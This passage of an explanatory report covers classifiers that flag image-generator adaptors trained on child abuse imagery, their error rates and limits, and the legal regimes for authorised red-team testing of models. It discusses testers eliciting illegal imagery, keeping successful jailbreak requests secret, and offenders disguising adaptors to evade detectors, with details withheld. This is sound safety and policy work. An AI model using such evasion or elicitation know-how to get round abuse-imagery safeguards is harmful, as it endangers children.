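Φ(Δ) = (1 / *mT*) × Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

- Δ is the adaptor, or more exactly the change it makes to the model's parameters.
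- νⱼ is one sample of noise, and *m* is the number of samples.
- *T* is the number of steps.
- *H*ₜ(Δ, νⱼ) is the list of activations at step *t*, when the adapted model starts from noise νⱼ.
- The two Σ signs mean "add up over all samples and all steps".
- Φ(Δ) is the result, a list of numbers that serves as the adaptor's fingerprint.

Suppose a tester recorded a single activation at two steps for each of two samples, and the values were 3 and 5 for the first sample and 4 and 8 for the second. The average would be 5. If harmless adaptors usually averaged about 2 and harmful ones about 6, the classifier would label this adaptor harmful. Real fingerprints are long lists of numbers, so the classifier weights each number, adds up the results to score each class, and picks the class with the highest score.

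With enough noise samples, the average settles to a stable value. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this value differs between harmful and harmless adaptors, so the team had to find out by experiment whether it does.

Noise has several advantages over text requests. A diffusion model already starts from noise, so the test suits how it works. The tester does not have to guess what an offender would type, which could be a private code word. Noise also contains no information about how somebody trained the adaptor, which makes it harder for the classifier to learn irrelevant patterns. It also avoids the legal risk of asking for abuse imagery. Because of that risk, Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided a well-known refinement in which a computer searches for the inputs that best separate the classes. The search might arrive at inputs that would produce abuse imagery, and a court might see it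 as an attempt to produce such imagery.

In a press release carried by WebWire, Suriyakumar said the team never runs the model "all the way to the end". According to the paper, the model goes through the noise-removal steps, but the team doesn't decode the result into an image. The difference could matter because US federal law counts stored data that can be converted into an image as an image. No court seems to have ruled on this kind of data.

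### Tests on lawful content

The team first trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, after using Thorn's software to remove any suspected abuse imagery. It varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on them. The experiments covered three image models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev), the largest of which has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest.

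For comparison, the team built a second classifier that used a compressed version of the adaptors' raw weights, without running the model. Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adaptors came from the same picture collections as the training adaptors. Both still did well on adaptors from new collections, but the raw-weights classifier did better on two of the three models.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspected that the method using raw weights was relying on irrelevant traces of where the pictures came from. They checked whether each method could distinguish adaptors trained on different collections of the same kind of image, such as two sets of ordinary photographs. The raw-weights method did this easily. Gaussian probing did little better than guessing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, which suggests that it mostly responds to whether the content is sexual. On Stable Diffusion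 XL, it also picked up some of the irrelevant traces.

This doesn't fully explain why the raw-weights classifier did better, since the collections in the harder test were new to both classifiers. An experiment with about a thousand adaptors from CivitAI, the sharing site, is more persuasive. Makers of adult adaptors tend to train them somewhat differently from other makers, and the raw-weights classifier seemed to use that difference as a shortcut. When the team disguised the weights without changing the adaptors' behaviour, this classifier became much less reliable, while Gaussian probing remained reliable.

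### Tests on abuse adaptors

The researchers never possessed abuse imagery or abuse adaptors. Authorised organisations kept the abuse adaptors, and the team tested its method on those adaptors under restrictions it does not describe in detail. It collected around 1,000 adaptors for the two lawful classes from CivitAI.

| Image model | Abuse adaptors | Caught | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged | Adult adaptors flagged |
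|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The error rates come from two places in the paper. The text gives exact figures only for FLUX, and a caption says that the classifier flagged 2–4% of adult adaptors. These figures agree if the caption rounds 1.90% up to 2%.

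Some of the adult adaptors may have been flagged correctly, because their makers may have included abuse imagery in the training data. On an ordinary subject, a researcher would settle this by generating a few pictures. Because that test could produce illegal images here, the true error rate for adult adaptors stays unknown until someone with legal authority investigates.

The raw-weights classifier did much worse on abuse adaptors. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier had so many input numbers and so few training examples that it probably learned coincidental patterns.

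Secrecy also affected the experiment. Because of security restrictions and limited computing power, the team used only 4 noise samples for FLUX, compared with 512 for the other two models. Each FLUX fingerprint therefore averages 120 recordings instead of 15,360, which may be one reason FLUX had the most false alarms among ordinary adaptors.

### "100 percent accuracy"

According to the press release, the method identified abuse adaptors "with 100 percent accuracy". The correct term is recall, the share of harmful adaptors that the classifier catches. A classifier that flagged every file would also achieve 100% recall, because recall does not measure false alarms.

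The samples were also small. A method that missed 15% of all abuse adaptors for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18 in the test. A method that missed 4% of those for FLUX would have about the same chance of catching all 74. These calculations assume the adaptors were a random sample. If a few offenders made most of them, the classifier might have learned to recognise those offenders' work and could do worse on anyone else's.

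Another possible shortcut is that the classifier partly learned to tell the adaptors' sources apart, since the lawful ones came from CivitAI and the abuse ones came from somewhere else. The experiments on lawful content make this less likely for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX than for Stable Diffusion XL. For lawful content, the team could check by leaving out whole collections. It reports no such check for the abuse adaptors, and with only 18 examples, leaving out a collection would have left little to learn from.

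The paper is more careful than the press release. It presents the results as evidence that the classes are separable in these data, "rather than as a claim of near-perfect detection in deployment settings". That caution seems about right. The result is still striking because the method missed none of the files, even though strangers had made them in unknown ways.

### False alarms on a large website

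As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when harmful cases are rare. Suppose people upload 100,000 adaptors to a website and 50 of them are harmful. The number of uploads is realistic, since Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied more than 230,000 models from CivitAI, but the 50 is invented because nobody knows the real number. A classifier that catches all 50 but also flags 1% of the innocent adaptors would flag about 1,000 innocent ones.

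| Innocent adaptors wrongly flagged | Innocent files flagged | Harmful files flagged | Share of flagged files that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 4,208 | 50 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 33% |

Screening would still be very useful to the website, which would have about 1,050 files to review instead of 100,000. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that CivitAI currently has to rely on users and outside organisations to report harmful models.

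The review is the difficult part. A moderator can read the description, look at the uploader's other files and check any sample pictures, but cannot run the adaptor to see what it makes. In the United States only the police could lawfully run it, and they may not have the staff to do so a thousand times. A mistake also matters more than it would with a copyright filter, because the website would be suspecting an innocent hobbyist of a very serious crime. A website that reported every flagged file to NCMEC without checking would repeat Amazon's mistake on a smaller scale. It would be more sensible not to publish a flagged file until somebody has reviewed it.

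The same classifier would be far more reliable in a police investigation. If officers seized 1,000 adaptors from suspects and 100 were harmful, a 1% false alarm rate would produce only 9 false alarms alongside the 100 correct flags. So the value of a flag depends heavily on where the file came from.

Researchers would need larger tests to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a big website. To be reasonably confident that it is below 0.1%, they would have to run the classifier on about 3,000 innocent adaptors without a false alarm. This testing is lawful, and hosting sites have plenty of innocent adaptors to test.

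### Reading the weights directly

In February 2026, *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, by Budd, Joshi and colleagues, proposed combining several kinds of check but left the controlled experiments for later. The study from the UK AI Security Institute went further by repeating Gaussian probing on harmless adaptors and comparing it with a less computationally demanding method that never runs the image model.

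The cheaper method starts from a simplified picture of what an adaptor does to one layer of a model:

Δ*W* = γ *w a*ᵀ

Here Δ*W* is the table of changes to the layer's parameters, *a* is the cue that the adaptor responds to, *w* is the direction in which it pushes the model's activations, and γ is the strength of the push. An adaptor for drawing cats might respond to any word its maker chose, but it has to push the model towards cats. The subject should therefore show up mainly in *w*. Real adaptors are more complicated than this formula, so the researchers use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the strongest direction in each layer. They give these directions to a simple classifier. An ordinary computer can do this without a graphics processor.

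| Task | Gaussian probing (AUROC) | Strongest directions (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds of subject, such as birds, scenes and faces | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| Child, youth or adult faces | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Groups of related animal species | 0.860 | 0.987 |

On the seven kinds of subject, the two methods made partly different mistakes, and combining them raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995. A website could use the method that needs less computation on every upload and Gaussian probing on the suspicious ones. If each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent adaptors and their mistakes were unrelated, both methods would flag about 10 of the 100,000. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap more than that, so the number would be higher.

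These results also suggest that the raw-weights classifier failed on abuse adaptors partly because it summarised the weights badly. Nobody has published a test of the newer summary on real abuse adaptors.

Africa and colleagues used the age of the people in the pictures as a stand-in for abuse imagery, and made the face adaptors from synthetic pictures. They also trained 270 adaptors on mixtures of adult and child faces. The larger the share of child faces, the more confidently the classifier labelled the adaptor as showing children, although it had not been trained on any mixtures. When the team applied the classifier to 627 adaptors for unrelated subjects, it made no confident errors. That is reassuring, but a true error rate of up to about 0.5% could produce the same result, and a rate of 0.5% would mean 500 false alarms in 100,000 uploads.

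This classifier detects only age, so it would label an innocent adaptor that illustrates children's books as childlike. To be useful to a website, a detector would have to recognise children and sexual content together, and Africa and colleagues say their results do not guarantee this.

Both teams also expect offenders to adapt. The British researchers found that their method still worked against several kinds of disguise, but they withheld the details of two others that were moderately effective. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds a weakness in Gaussian probing to tell them privately and to publish only after websites have fixed it. This secrecy is reasonable, but it means the public cannot tell how easy the methods are to evade.

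### What about the original models?

Gaussian probing detects whether somebody trained an adaptor on abuse imagery. The press release describes something broader, a way to test "whether a model is capable of generating CSAM". The experiments with children and glasses by Creţu and colleagues suggest that a model can probably have that ability without any such training. If a general model combined children and sexual content in the same way, there might be no adaptor to examine. Even when there is an adaptor, an innocent result doesn't rule out that the model underneath can already produce abuse imagery.

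Suriyakumar's team hopes to extend the method to original models, but this will be hard. A classifier needs many labelled examples of each class. People have made hundreds of thousands of adaptors but far fewer original models, and the original models differ so much in design that their activations are hard to compare. Somebody would also have to label each original model by whether it can produce abuse imagery, which requires the illegal test that the method was meant to avoid.

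So the method helps hosting websites and the police much more than it helps the developer of a general image generator. It doesn't measure how often a model produces illegal images, which is roughly what a European regulator would want to know to judge whether a provider's safeguards are adequate.

### Who can check the result?

Outsiders can repeat the work on lawful content. The British study partly did so, although the British team had discussed its research with members of the first team. Outsiders would have to train their own adult adaptors, because Suriyakumar and colleagues planned to delete theirs on publication. The adult pictures came from the internet, and some might have shown people who never consented.

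Nobody outside the team can repeat the test on abuse adaptors. The paper does not disclose who holds them, how the team gained access, or how anyone verified their contents, with good reason, since such details could help someone find the files. But this means the most important result in the field depends on one team's account of 126 files. Thorn, which helped to develop the method, also expected to help organisations deploy it. Nothing suggests that the result is wrong, and Thorn has good reason to want a tool that works, but an independent check would be more useful than another experiment on faces or birds.

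Such a check would not require wider access to the files. The standard comparison that Rolan and colleagues suggested for detection software could also work here if an authorised organisation mixed the abuse adaptors with innocent ones from the same sources. Teams submitting classifiers would not need to know where the adaptors came from.

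## Can the law permit testing safely?

The law can probably permit testing safely, as long as the permission is narrow and somebody independent checks how testers use it. Britain has gone furthest. Since 29 June 2026, its ministers have been able to let chosen organisations ask AI models for abuse imagery to make the models safer, but it is unclear whether anyone has received permission yet. For now, the evidence that such a scheme could work comes mostly from its design and from how the law treats computer security research.

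### What the British law covers

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges. Without those regulations, the section doesn't protect anyone. The Act describes two kinds of test. Testers may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a piece of technology to create illegal material, or whether people could use an ordinary product, such as a general image generator, to create it.

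An authorised charity could help hosting websites by testing suspicious files, since the websites' own moderators cannot lawfully run an adaptor that Gaussian probing has flagged. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that ministers could permit organisations to possess models adapted for abuse, for example to find out what the models can do.

According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the original clause covered only investigations of abuse-image generators. In November 2025 ministers widened it to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the Bill through the House of Lords, added in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the clause would also cover advice on grooming children, so testers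 could examine chatbots as well as image models.

The Act lists the offences for which regulations may provide a defence. The main ones for England and Wales are below. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists.

| Material | What a tester might otherwise commit a crime by doing |
|---|---|
| Abuse imagery, including AI-made images | Making, sharing or possessing it |
| Models adapted to make abuse imagery | Making, possessing or supplying them |
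| Written advice on abusing children | Possessing it |
| Intimate images of adults | Creating or sharing them without consent |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it |

The list contains no terrorism offences, so a researcher who persuaded a chatbot to write a terrorist manual would still have to rely on the "reasonable excuse" defence in section 58 of the Terrorism Act. The list also leaves out two pornography offences created by the Act that established it. One covers realistic images in which a participant is, or pretends to be, under 16. Someone testing an image generator could easily produce such images. Neither offence was in force in late August 2026, and ministers can add both to the list by regulation.

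### Why the details are missing

Parliament left almost everything else to ministers. They may attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the scheme's running costs. They may also create a new offence for testers who break the conditions, punishable by a fine at most. The defence covers only work done during testing or in connection with it, so someone who kept the images for their own use would presumably still face the ordinary charges and a possible prison sentence.

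The UK government justified this approach by saying that the organisations that need to test will change, and that a delay in approving a new one could leave dangerous models untested. It also said that AI changes too quickly for Parliament to fix the technical conditions in an Act. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without asking Parliament. The memorandum compares these authorisations to contractual or regulatory decisions.

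These are good reasons for leaving out the technical rules, such as how to store or delete an image, but weaker reasons for leaving out the basic ones. Section 111 does not require ministers to say whom they have authorised, or testers to publish what they find. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Hanson promised the Lords "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", but the Act doesn't specify who would provide that oversight.

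### Waiting for the first tester

It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations under section 111. Mai and colleagues reported in 2026 that the defence was not yet in operation, and it cannot protect anyone until both Houses approve regulations. Until then, a British developer who asks a model for abuse imagery faces much the same legal risk as before the Act, and nobody can use the scheme to find out whether the law was what kept developers from testing.

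Some delay is reasonable, since safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing have to be ready before the first test. The UK government said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to design them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is helping the Home Office to consult companies, child-safety groups, police and academics about the conditions. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations", including AI developers and charities.

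In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published guidance on what companies should do before and after such tests. It suggests ways for developers to make their models harder to misuse or adapt, and for hosting websites to monitor uploads, restrict access and respond to misuse. It also lists unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting abuse imagery in training data and model output.

The guidance is voluntary. Members of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether the government would make it mandatory. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Narayan (2026) pointed to existing law and to the measures already in the Bill. A developer could therefore learn from an authorised test that its safeguards fail and still be free to ignore the guidance. Other laws, such as the Online Safety Act, might oblige it to act, depending on the product.

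### Permission without a duty

Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the testing defence but said "this cannot be optional", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The NSPCC wanted the law to require developers to use it.

Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, made the same complaint in the Lords in March 2026, calling the defence "permission, not obligation" (Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026)). Her amendment (UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers) would have made online service providers assess the likelihood that people could use their services to create abuse imagery. Providers covered by the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and agree on steps to reduce it. Those outside the Act would have answered to the National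 Crime Agency.

Hanson replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty, and that police should spend their time protecting children and arresting offenders. He promised a separate amendment to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Kidron said officials had been unable to tell her whether this would cover generative models in general. Lord Davies, speaking for the Conservative opposition, worried that companies would assess themselves. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March 2026 debate, he asked what standard they would have to meet and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. Kidron thought Ofcom could settle such questions in guidance, as regulators usually do. The Act as passed does not require companies to carry out these assessments.

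Davies's questions were fair, but they apply at least as much to a voluntary scheme. If companies can choose whether to test, those with good safeguards are the most likely to volunteer, and those that do badly can withhold their results. The public would then see results from a selected sample of models and might conclude that image generators are safer than they are.

A company may also have a legal reason not to test. Suppose it tests its generator, finds that the model produces abuse imagery, and takes three months to fix the problem. A victim's lawyer could use the test result to show that the company knew. One peer argued in the same debate that a duty to assess the risk would help parents who sue. Such a duty would also reduce the legal advantage of not testing, because a company that had not assessed the risk would be breaking the law.

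The law could require developers to assess a risk without requiring them to generate abuse imagery. It would be odd to demand the direct test from every small developer while authorising only a handful of organisations to run it. Parliament could require all providers to use lawful proxy tests and send the most worrying models to an authorised laboratory. That seems better than leaving the choice to the companies, and it would not need hundreds of licences. Ministers have not ruled out a duty. Narayan, when asked about making tests of AI models a legal requirement, replied that "no option is off the table".

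### Europe and the United States

The EU's ban on systems that generate abuse imagery permits authorised testing only where a member state's law allows it. A provider might therefore run a test legally in one country but commit a crime by running it in another. This is awkward because regulators throughout the EU will expect evidence that safeguards work.

Permission under British law would not solve this for foreign companies. An authorised laboratory in Britain could test an American or European model and send the developer a written report. It probably could not send the images, because the engineers who received them might be breaking their own country's law. The location of the computers could also matter if the tester were in London and the model ran on a server in California.

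Neither Arkansas's exception nor the state safe harbours that OpenAI has requested can protect anyone from federal prosecutors. They would still be useful if Congress created a federal exception, because a tester needs protection from both state and federal prosecutors.

Pfefferkorn has urged Congress to create a safe harbour for developers who red team their models for abuse imagery. To be of much use, it would have to cover making images as well as possessing them, because testers would otherwise be legally exposed as soon as the model produced an image. It would also have to let colleagues on the same test share results, and apply to both federal statutes that cover AI-made images.

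A bill introduced by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim in 2025 would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse imagery, using voluntary guidelines from the government's standards agency. That would be worthwhile, but models trained on clean data would still need testing.

### The example of computer security

Computer security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Someone has to try to break into a system to find out whether it keeps intruders out, and the main US hacking law makes no explicit exception for doing this to improve security. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make products safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner does not qualify.

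This policy protects researchers based on what they do, so they don't need to apply for permission first. A student who finds a flaw in a popular app has the same protection as a large company. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. States can still prosecute researchers, and the owner of the system can still sue them. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra research the policy led to.

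In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who get around technical locks on AI systems to study harmful output, although the Justice Department had supported the idea. The office thought companies' control over their own platforms was a bigger obstacle than copyright law. In December 2025 Portugal went further than the US policy by writing a protection for security researchers into its cybercrime law, with conditions such as reporting flaws promptly.

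The Justice Department could issue a similar policy on abuse imagery without waiting for Congress, but a statute would be much safer. Company lawyers might not trust the policy, because a future administration could withdraw it. Federal law sets no time limit for prosecuting most felonies involving abuse imagery, so that administration could, in principle, charge people over tests from years before.

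Lawmakers also have good reason to be stricter about abuse imagery than about hacking. A security researcher can often work on a device they own without harming anybody. Someone who tests an image generator may create a sexual picture that resembles a real child, and a person who wants such pictures could pretend to be a tester. Requiring approval in advance makes sense for this kind of testing, though it would be excessive for most security research.

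### Companies' own rules

Even if the law permits testing, a company can still refuse to let outsiders test its model. Most developers' terms of service forbid users to seek harmful output, and the developer can close the account of anyone who does. For example, the image company Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce frames from famous films. He opened a new account to continue testing, and the company banned him again.

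*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reported in 2024 that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested models or published the results. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They also asked companies to promise not to close these people's accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

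Companies already had programmes that gave selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues thought these were a poor substitute because they reached only part of the research community, had too little money and were not independent of the companies' interests. Universities or other outside bodies could help by deciding which researchers deserved protection, so that companies would not choose their own critics.

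Since then companies have invited more outside testing, mostly on their own terms. OpenAI, for example, has offered rewards to people who find a way past its models' biological safeguards, but it chose the participants from among applicants and required them to keep their findings confidential. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward schemes for many companies, published a standard promise not to sue over AI research, which companies can adopt. This is progress for people who study bias, privacy or weapons advice. It does little for those who study abuse imagery, because a company's promise doesn't protect them from criminal prosecution.

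### How many illegal images would a test need?

The number of abuse images testers would produce under an exemption depends mostly on what the test is meant to show, though opponents may imagine huge collections.

If the tester only wants to know whether a model can produce an illegal image, the test can stop at the first one. A model that produces one in 1% of attempts would take 100 attempts on average. A safe model might produce none, and the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without an illegal image to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

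Estimating a rate takes more attempts than the simpler test. For a rate of about 1%, a tester would need about 9,500 attempts to get within 0.2 percentage points, and roughly 95 of the pictures would be illegal. A developer might want such an estimate to compare two safeguards. An authorisation could require testers to justify such a study and to use the simpler test otherwise.

These numbers are small compared with what hotlines already handle. According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse imagery, or links to it, in 2025. Hotlines show that an organisation can do this kind of work lawfully for many years, although their staff view existing material rather than create it.

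Testers could also reduce the danger of leaks by working on isolated computers and deleting each image once they had recorded the result. Software could sort some of the images so that people saw fewer of them, though somebody would have to check its work for mistakes. The wording of a successful request may be harder to protect than the images, because a tester could remember a short sentence and repeat it to someone else. The same wording might also work on other companies' models. Testers should therefore keep successful requests secret until developers have had a chance to fix the weakness, as security researchers usually do.

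None of this rules out a dishonest tester. But an organisation can log every request, require two people to be present and allow unannounced inspections. Offenders can already run open-weight models at home without anyone watching, so they would have little reason to seek images in a closely supervised laboratory.

### A small circle of testers

Under a tightly controlled scheme, nobody outside the few authorised organisations could check their findings. If the government authorised only large developers and a charity that works closely with them, critics could reasonably ask whether the testers were too forgiving. The charity might also be campaigning for new laws, which could make it too severe. High fees might keep out universities and small companies.

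Ministers could deal with much of this through the conditions they attach to authorisation. They could publish the names of authorised testers, the number of models each had tested and the reasons for refusing any applicant. They could also require a second authorised organisation to repeat a sample of the tests. If two laboratories got very different rates from the same model, everyone would learn that the method needed work. None of these steps would reveal an image or a successful request.

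Authorising at least one academic group would probably be worth the extra risk, because such a group is more likely than developers to ask whether the tests themselves are any good. Developers will mostly ask whether their own products are safe enough to release.

### Models that change after release

Testing an open-weight model before release cannot show what people will do with it afterwards. AISI accepts this, saying that checks on the original model alone "cannot fully prevent misuse". Offenders could still fine-tune the model to make things it could not before. A developer who advertised a clean result for the original version might even mislead people.

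A tester could make the result more useful by altering the model first, for example by fine-tuning a copy on ordinary pictures of children, as Creţu and colleagues did, and then asking it directly for abuse imagery. The definitions in the Act seem wide enough to allow this if the regulations do. Testers could also record how much effort it took, since a model that needs a week of expert work is less dangerous than one that needs ten minutes. Training a copy on real abuse imagery would be a more realistic test, but it would use survivors' images again and create a new tool for abuse, so ministers should be very reluctant to permit it.

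The most valuable use of the British scheme might be to find out how reliable proxy tests are. An authorised laboratory could run both a proxy test and the direct test on twenty models. If the models that readily combined children with glasses also produced abuse imagery, developers in countries without a testing exemption could rely on the proxy with more confidence. If the two results were only weakly related, regulators would know not to accept the proxy as proof of safety. The laboratory could publish the comparison without the images, and researchers who can never run the direct test could use it.
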